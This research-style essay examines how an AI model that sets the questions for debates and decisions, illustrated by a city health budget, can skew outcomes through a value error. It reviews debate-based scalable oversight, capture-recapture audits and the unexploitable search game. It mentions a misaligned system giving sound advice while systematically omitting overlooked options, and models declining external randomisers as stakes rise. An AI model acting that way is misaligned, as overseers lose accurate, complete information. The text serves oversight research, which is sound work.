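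Critics often complain that a kritik gives the judge nothing to vote for. Zompetti and Lain reply that a judge can endorse the process of questioning assumptions. That may be reasonable in an educational activity, but a city with money to spend needs something more definite. Chen writes in *Taking on Tech Debate* that a kritik usually includes an alternative, along with a framework for judging the debate, links to the opponent's case and the resulting harms.

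Critics also object when a problem isn't "unique" to the plan, meaning it would exist without the plan too. Zompetti and Lain mention an American Debate Association rule that required kritiks to be unique. A similar rule would be a mistake in the city's debates because it would exclude the objections that debaters already have the least reason to make. For example, the assumption that patients should pay supports both the fine and the deposit, so an objection to it isn't unique to either.

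The success of a kritik depends heavily on the judge. Slow Boring quotes one judge who refused in advance to vote for arguments in defence of capitalism. It also describes a league whose board in 2019 elected a group of candidates opposed to critical theory. The new members chose championship judges who wouldn't vote for kritiks, and kritiks became less common. A city could likewise discourage objections by choosing officials who dislike them, without changing any written rule.

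Student debaters are also known to abuse such challenges. Slow Boring complains that well-funded teams use kritiks to surprise opponents who have prepared for the official topic. Smith, who defends kritiks, admits that some teams might retreat to the edges of a topic to avoid a debate, and wants every kritik to make a good-faith connection to the topic. Timing rules can reduce the surprise. NCFCA (2025), an American student league, lets debaters persuade judges to use any reasonable method of deciding, but tells judges to disregard lines of argument first raised in rebuttal speeches.

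Smith sees kritiks as a response to other people's control over the agenda. Powerful schools vote together on the topic, so the controversies that interest many kritik teams never win the vote. The precedent is encouraging because these teams found a way to raise subjects that the topic left out, but they already cared about those subjects. A copy of the city's model could have the same right to object, yet be no more likely to raise what the original left out.

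### Overriding the judges' answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers debates that break a claim into small questions for human judges to answer. It proposes a rule that lets a debater block some of these questions. Let H(x) be the human answer to question x, and let μ be the distribution of questions. Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, but that nobody knows which ones.

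Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob decides which questions to block, and whenever one of them comes up, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. He must keep to the limit

Pr(Bob blocks x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If both players had unlimited computing power, Alice would win exactly when her argument would still hold with errors in any fraction ε of the answers. Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. Alice loses if her case depends on a single answer, because Bob can change it. If she needs a majority of 41 answers and 35 support her, 25 still do after Bob changes ten, so she wins.

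A list of every question Bob would block could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking it whether to block each question as it arises. The system can also test Cliff on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't block too many. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

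The choice of μ also matters because people may be reliable on the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters might steer them towards strange questions that they often get wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) raises a similar point about conversations with a single model. The model's answers can influence which questions come next, so any limit on errors has to hold whatever has been said so far.

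In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε when many questions have no known answers. Irving replied that where extra time and expertise produce more accurate answers, researchers could estimate the error rate that way, although they would also need to know μ. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

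Dai also suspected that the rule might give Bob too much power. Suppose the judges could say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could change every one of them. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the judges. Irving's reply didn't address this example. The same problem could affect an argument about home visits, if only a few of the questions people normally answer concern dementia.

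Blocking corrects judges' errors more directly than it corrects the question setter's. When the official says that surgery is better than the website, the answer is correct and Bob has no reason to change it. The city's loss comes from a question that nobody asked, so there is no answer for Bob to override.

Irving notes that researchers can always find out which questions trained debaters send to people. A city could compare those questions with the ones its residents normally ask. If 5% of residents' questions concerned dementia and none of the debaters' questions did, the city would have good reason to review the agenda. The comparison could still underrepresent residents with advanced dementia, who don't send in many questions themselves.

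### Who frames the meta-question?

A debate about whether a question is right also needs a question, which someone has to write. The city's model might generate the question "Should the shortlist include a second digital project?" A correct verdict on that would still leave home visits off the list. The city could hold another debate about whether this was the right meta-question, but that debate would need a question too, and the same value error could affect the wording each time.

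A fixed general question, such as "Is this the best available action?", stops this regress. People could write it once and use it for every decision. If the model recommends surgery, the opposing debater wins by naming something better. The question lists no rivals, so the model can't leave one out. It also has a yes-or-no answer, which formal methods require, including the one by Li and colleagues, who nonetheless expect descriptions of real tasks to be somewhat open-ended.

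Barnes and colleagues' rules stop a similar regress. However many objections the debaters raise, the judge's final question is always whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it. A limit on the number of rounds ensures that the debate ends.

Even a general question needs some interpretation. "Available" might mean any project the city could legally fund, or only those its staff have costed. "Best" depends on whose interests count and how much each counts. If the model decides what these words mean in each case, it is still setting part of the agenda. The city could define them in advance, but it wouldn't yet know which definitions would matter.

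The general question also works only if the opposing debater names the missing project and the official recognises its value. Let n be the probability that the debater names home visits, and a the probability that the official then prefers them to surgery. If the city otherwise funds surgery, its average regret is

3(1 − na).

Suppose the official recognises the value of home visits 90% of the time when an opponent names them. An opponent with a 40% chance of naming them reduces the average regret from 3 to 1.92. An opponent that shares most of the model's blind spots, and so has a 4% chance of naming them, reduces it only to 2.89.

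If the official has the same value error, a better opponent won't help. Suppose all the benefit of home visits goes to people with dementia. An official who gives these people less than 70% of their proper weight will value the visits at less than 7 and choose surgery, even if the debater names home visits and describes them accurately.

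## Taking the choice of questions away from the model

Letting debaters object to a question helps only if one of them notices what is wrong with it. A city could instead reduce the model's control over the agenda by having someone else write the questions, check them or choose between them. Each method has a drawback, and none removes every error.

### Questions that people write in advance

The simplest remedy is for people to choose the questions before the model starts work. Each January, the council could choose twelve health questions to debate that year, including whether care homes give residents enough pain relief. The model could not then leave that question out. The council would need staff time to write the list, and a problem that came up in June might have to wait until the following year.

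Medical researchers have a well-developed version of this. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) discusses evidence that patients and health professionals want different research from what scientists do. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, tries to correct this by bringing patients, carers and clinicians together to choose research questions about a condition. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* describes the procedure. A steering group runs a survey to collect unanswered questions, searches the literature to see what researchers already know, and then runs a second survey to rank the questions, usually producing a top 10.

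Each partnership has to find its own funding, so choosing ten questions this way is fairly expensive. *How to incorporate patient and public perspectives* also warns that priorities can change over time and that some groups may not have had a chance to take part. The second problem would be serious for the city, because people with advanced dementia can't answer a survey about what to debate, just as they can't answer one about surgery. Carers can answer for them, but the answers may partly reflect the carers' own needs.

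### Separate lists from separate setters

The city could also ask several setters to list questions independently and then combine the lists. Nurses and relatives could write one list and a model another. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, recommend that people write their list before seeing the model's, because otherwise the model's ideas may anchor theirs.

Someone still has to combine the lists. Simon and Siebert demonstrate this by combining nine objectives for a defence department's energy policy, written as if by people, with twelve from a model. Six objectives appeared on both lists and nine on only one. Simon and Siebert kept just three of those nine. They had good reasons to remove repetition, but an editor with a value error could remove questions that only the nurses had thought of. To prevent this, the city could let the editor merge duplicates but not delete anything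 else.

Using models from different companies is much cheaper than organising a survey. In the development runs of his research agent, Fujimura gave almost the same instructions, in Japanese, to two models. Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidate questions on Japanese institutions and data, while gpt-6.1-sol based none on them. Two runs of gpt-6.1-sol with similar instructions were much more alike, sharing seven of their 15 questions although neither run had access to the other. Molinaro and colleagues also found little variability between runs of the same model.

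A second model family can therefore add subjects that the first would miss. But different families also share many errors, and models that choose different countries don't necessarily care about different people.

### Estimating how many questions are missing

The city can also use two separate lists to estimate how many questions are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) studies a version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested for estimating the number of errors in a text.

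Suppose there are N questions worth asking. One setter finds a share p of them and the other finds a share q. The lists then have lengths of about a = pN and b = qN. If the setters work independently, they have about c = pqN questions in common, so

ab / c ≈ (pN × qN) / (pqN) = N.

Suppose two independent setters list 40 and 30 questions, with 20 in common. The second setter found half of the first setter's questions, so it probably found about half of all questions. Its list has 30 questions, so the estimated total is 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The two lists together contain 50 different questions (40 + 30 − 20), which suggests that 10 are missing.

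Now suppose the setters are copies of one model and have 28 questions in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43. The lists contain 42 different questions, so only one seems to be missing.

If there are really 60 questions, the copies have missed 18. The table shows what happens as the overlap grows while the lists stay the same length.

| Questions in common | Different questions listed | Estimated total | Apparently missing | Really missing, if there are 60 |
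|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 14 |
| 28 | 42 | 43 | 1 | 18 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

In general, the estimated number of missing questions is

(a − c)(b − c) / c,

which falls as c rises. The true number is N − a − b + c, which rises by one with every extra question in common. Correlated errors therefore make the audit look most reassuring when it is least informative.

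An overlap of 28 could also mean that there are only about 43 questions, and the lists alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. According to *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), all methods of this kind need an assumption that the data cannot test, and different assumptions can fit the same data equally well but give very different totals. The paper recommends giving no estimate if no assumption seems appropriate.

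*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used two methods to find references to African and Latin American countries in a sample of 2,000 markets on Polymarket, a betting site. One method found 49 and the other 56, with 30 in common, so together they found 75. A slightly corrected version of the formula gave an estimated total of about 91. According to the paper, the two methods were positively correlated, so the true total was probably higher.

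A third list can help detect the problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are dependent requires another one. For example, the city could ask nurses for 20 questions without showing them the copies' lists. Those lists should include nearly all of the nurses' questions if the copies had found 42 of 43 questions, but only about 14 if they had found 42 of 60. This check works as long as the nurses don't tend to miss the same questions as the copies.

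Even independent setters may all miss the same question because it is hard to think of. One of the method's conditions, according to *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, is that everyone in the population has the same chance of appearing in a source. Suppose that, besides the 60 questions, there are 15 about people with dementia that neither setter would ever list. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate would still be 60.

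The estimate is also imprecise for short lists. If one setter finds two-thirds of 60 questions and a second, working independently, finds half, chance alone would typically move the estimated total by five or six. Klazar proves that the formula becomes reliable as the number of errors in a text grows, but at these detection rates his theorem guarantees nothing about a text with only 60. The city should probably treat an estimate of ten missing questions as a reason to keep looking, and an estimate of one as weak evidence that it can stop.

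### Reviewing decisions at random

Some decisions, such as the one to shorten visiting hours in care homes, are never debated because the model classes them as routine. The city could find such cases by picking decisions at random and asking people whether each should have been debated. The sample has to come from all decisions, because a sample of debated ones would leave out these mistakes.

Suppose the city makes 2,000 decisions a year without a debate, and 5% of them needed one. If staff review 60 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of these mistakes is

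1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

At three hours per review, this would take 180 hours a year, which most cities could manage. But reviewers don't notice every mistake. If they notice 40% of the mistakes in what they review, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 70%. If the reviewer is a copy of the model and notices only 4%, the chance falls to 11%. Finding no mistakes is therefore reassuring only if the city knows what share its reviewers notice.

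The city could test them by adding a few decisions with known mistakes to the sample. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) presents statistical methods for estimating how common defects are and how often inspectors detect them. The city could also use capture-recapture if two inspectors record which defects they both found, but this has the same problem of shared blind spots.

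A random sample of decisions can reveal that the city cut visiting hours without a debate, but it would miss that nobody considered pain relief, because there was no decision to sample. To find such questions, the city could instead choose residents at random, including people in care homes, and have someone visit each one to find out what the city should be deciding about their care. This is slower than reading files, but the model has no influence over who is chosen.

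### Asking the same question in several ways

The city could also hold debates on several wordings and decompositions of a question and flag the question for human review if the verdicts conflict. Irving argues that an oversight procedure can avoid systematic errors in human answers only by asking different questions.

With three wordings and two ways of splitting the task, the city needs six debates instead of one. It will also get some false alarms. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the six verdicts will disagree on about 26% of good questions with two options. The city could flag only questions with at least two dissenting verdicts, which would reduce false alarms to about 3% but miss some flaws that affect a single wording.

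Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal condition. One agent chaired the meeting and made the final decision. When the chair was given no personality, all three runs of a case agreed 50% of the time. When it was told to be autocratic or avoidant, full agreement rose to 85–90%.

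This didn't mean the decisions had become more reliable. The autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs and the avoidant chair in 2%. If a chair nearly always makes the same decision, its decisions will agree whatever the case, and Bai and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce full agreement in 81–86% of cases. Similarly, a model that always gives dementia too little weight could produce six wordings that all lead to surgery.

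The wordings therefore need to differ in what they assume. "A fine or a deposit?" and "Should patients pay before or after a missed appointment?" both assume that patients should pay, so comparing them won't reveal that assumption. Adding "How can the city reduce missed appointments?" might. People with different views could write the alternatives. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which studied how AI models would vote in Swiss referendums, used the government's own texts in four languages and at three levels of detail, the longest of which included arguments for and against.

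Training could help a model recognise when a question lacks information. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) kept the evidence in each problem fixed while changing the framing and the values to apply. In some problems, it replaced values that the model needed with irrelevant text. The models learned to identify when they had too little information to justify a decision. That might help with the survey that left out people with dementia, but only if the model treats their answers as necessary information.

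### Unexploitable search

Even with a good list of questions, someone has to choose between those that seem about equally worth asking, and a slight preference can settle every close choice the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Unexploitable search*, published in May 2025, proposes a way to stop an AI system from exploiting such choices.

The institute was concerned about deliberate misuse. For example, a misaligned system might give researchers sound advice about which experiments to run while systematically failing to mention things they had overlooked. Each piece of advice would look good, so rewarding good advice wouldn't prevent the pattern. The proposed solution is a game between two players:

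1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output for the task.
3. If the classifier doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the classifier does not label evil.

If Alice keeps favouring one kind of output, Bob can choose a classifier that labels that kind evil and then offer an equally good alternative. He can do this without knowing whether she has a hidden goal, or what it is. Her best defence is to be unpredictable. If computing power is unlimited, the game has only one equilibrium, in which she chooses uniformly at random from all the high-scoring outputs.

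Rewarding a model for variety alone would be less useful, because the model could vary things that don't matter, such as the names of variables in a program. The institute suggests defining Bob's classifiers with short prompts, which can describe a meaningful property of an output but not an arbitrary renaming of variables.

The first, modest goal is for at least half of Alice's outputs to be good, provided that every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well. One commenter objected that Bob could label good outputs evil too, so the game might make a well-behaved Alice produce bad outputs half the time. Another replied that safety concerns only a tiny part of what Bob could choose to classify, so against a well-behaved Alice he would mostly target harmless habits. The institute says it isn't clear how well the game works when the players have limited computing power, and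 the proposal reports no experiments.

Randomising would also help with a sincere model. Suppose ten questions are equally good, the council has time for five, and three of the ten are about people who can't speak for themselves. A model that gives these people slightly too little weight would leave out all three questions every time. If the council draws lots, each question has a 50% chance of being chosen, and the chance that all three are left out is only 1 in 12. The council loses almost nothing by drawing lots, because the questions are equally good.

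The council should draw the lots itself. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models asked to choose at random in a simple game made nearly the same choice every time. They followed set probabilities closely once they had an external randomiser, but as their own prize in the game rose, some models declined to use it.

Drawing lots removes any consistent preference among the questions in the draw, but it doesn't affect which questions are left out. In the earlier example, the model gave the question about pain relief a score of 56, and the council debated only questions above 60, so a draw among those questions would never select it. Lowering the cutoff to 50 would give it a chance, but weaker questions might then be drawn in place of better ones.

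A random draw can't select a question that nobody has thought of. If Alice and Bob are both copies of a model that never thinks of home visits, Alice won't choose them even if she picks perfectly at random among the projects she finds, and Bob can't offer them as an alternative. Randomising more often doesn't help, because the chance is zero each time.

The commenter who objected to the game preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a human would do in its place. This might stop the model from choosing some strange questions, but it would also teach it to leave out whatever people usually leave out.

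### The case for letting the model choose

People leave out a great deal when they list what matters to them in a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. The students then saw a list of 28 possible objectives and ticked the relevant ones. On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 6.0 objectives they had already listed and 7.6 they hadn't. Of these students, 71% had left at least one of their top five objectives off their original list, and 10% had left off the most important one.

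If people forget so much about their own lives, a council will surely miss important questions about other people's. A model might do better, because it may have been trained on research about untreated pain in dementia that no official has read, and it doesn't get tired. The officials may also have the same value error as the model, or a worse one.

Simon and Siebert compared lists of objectives from GPT-4o Mini, a small and now very old model, with those that decision analysts had published for six real problems, such as evacuating large buildings. The model's lists had a median score for completeness of 2.75 out of 7. For evacuations, the model left out the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives. But Ralph Keeney, who had written the published list, thought both the model's lists were better than most individuals could create. Current models are far more capable and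 might well produce more complete lists.

More careful prompting had a mixed effect. On two of the problems, Simon and Siebert asked the model to work through several ways of finding objectives and to revise its list after criticism. The lists became shorter and less repetitive. The completeness score rose from 3 to 4 on the problem about cybersecurity but fell from 5 to 4.5 on the one about developing drugs.

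The business students recognised what they had missed as soon as they saw it. This is a good argument for letting the model add questions to a list that people have written, without letting it remove any. Suppose people find 50% of the important questions and the model independently finds 70%. Together they find 85%. On questions about people with dementia, the model might find only 10%, but together they would still find 55%, slightly more than the people would alone.

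People can also get better at making lists. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that participants produced more objectives, with no drop in quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. A council could try both methods before it asks the model.

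Letting people write the questions first and the model add to them seems better than giving either full control. But the council would have more questions to choose from, and if it asked the model to rank them, the value error could affect the agenda again.

### An experiment that would measure the problem

Researchers could directly measure how much a model's value error matters when the model sets the questions. They could write 125 fictional budget cases, each with a dozen possible projects, and decide in advance how much each project is worth. They would then train a model to count benefits to people who can't speak for themselves at 30% of their true value. Training the model to do this is better than instructing it to, because a model following an instruction might only be playing a role.

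In one arm of the experiment, this model would read each case file and write a question with two options. In a second arm, people would write the questions from the same files. In both arms, identical debaters would argue before the same judge, and the researchers would compare the value of the projects the judge chose. People and models differ in many ways besides the value error, so a version of the model without the special training should write the questions in a third arm.

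The results might look like these invented ones, in which the best project is always worth 10:

| Who sets the question | Judge's accuracy | Average menu loss | Average choice loss | Average value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the value error | 95% | 3.0 | 0.15 | 6.85 |
| Same model without it | 95% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 9.35 |
| People | 95% | 1.0 | 0.15 | 8.85 |

With results like these, a study that measured only the judge's accuracy would find no difference between the arms. If the people made worse decisions than the model with the error, that would be a strong argument for letting the model choose. Using every case in every arm would make small differences easier to detect. If the difference between two arms had a standard deviation of 4 across cases, 125 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1.

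The researchers would have to decide whether to give the debaters the value error too. In practice the debaters would often be copies of the setter, so the most realistic version gives them the error in every arm. Repeating the experiment with debaters that don't have the error would show how often those debaters bring up a missing project. The researchers could also add arms to test the remedies, such as a second model family or a draw.

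No published study appears to have done exactly this, but several are partly similar. Bai and colleagues generated the medical evidence for each case once and reused it word for word in all 360 runs, changing only the instructions to the chair and its deputy. Any difference between the chairs' decisions on a case therefore had to come from those instructions or from chance. But their chair made the final ruling and did not set the question. An experiment on question setting could keep the case files fixed in the same way, though it would need new debates for each new question.

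*The Social Laboratory* (2025) paired the same two argumentative debaters with different moderators. The debaters' final positions were closer together when the moderator tried to build consensus than when it was neutral. This shows that a third party can affect the outcome, although the moderator did so during the discussion.

*Silencer* (2025) compared model-written and human-written questions, but in tests of ability. Models got inflated scores on tests they had written. Some of the inflation remained after people reworded the questions and supplied the answers, which suggests that the models had chosen subjects they were good at. Letting a model label the answers inflated its score more than letting it choose the questions did.

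Existing measures of oversight would need to change for this experiment. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes comparing the reward an agent gets for arguing for the true answer with the reward it gets for arguing for the false one. This comparison works for many kinds of oversight, but the question is fixed in advance. AISI has expressed interest in new evaluation methods that include models with deliberately planted flaws, and a value error would be a natural flaw to plant.
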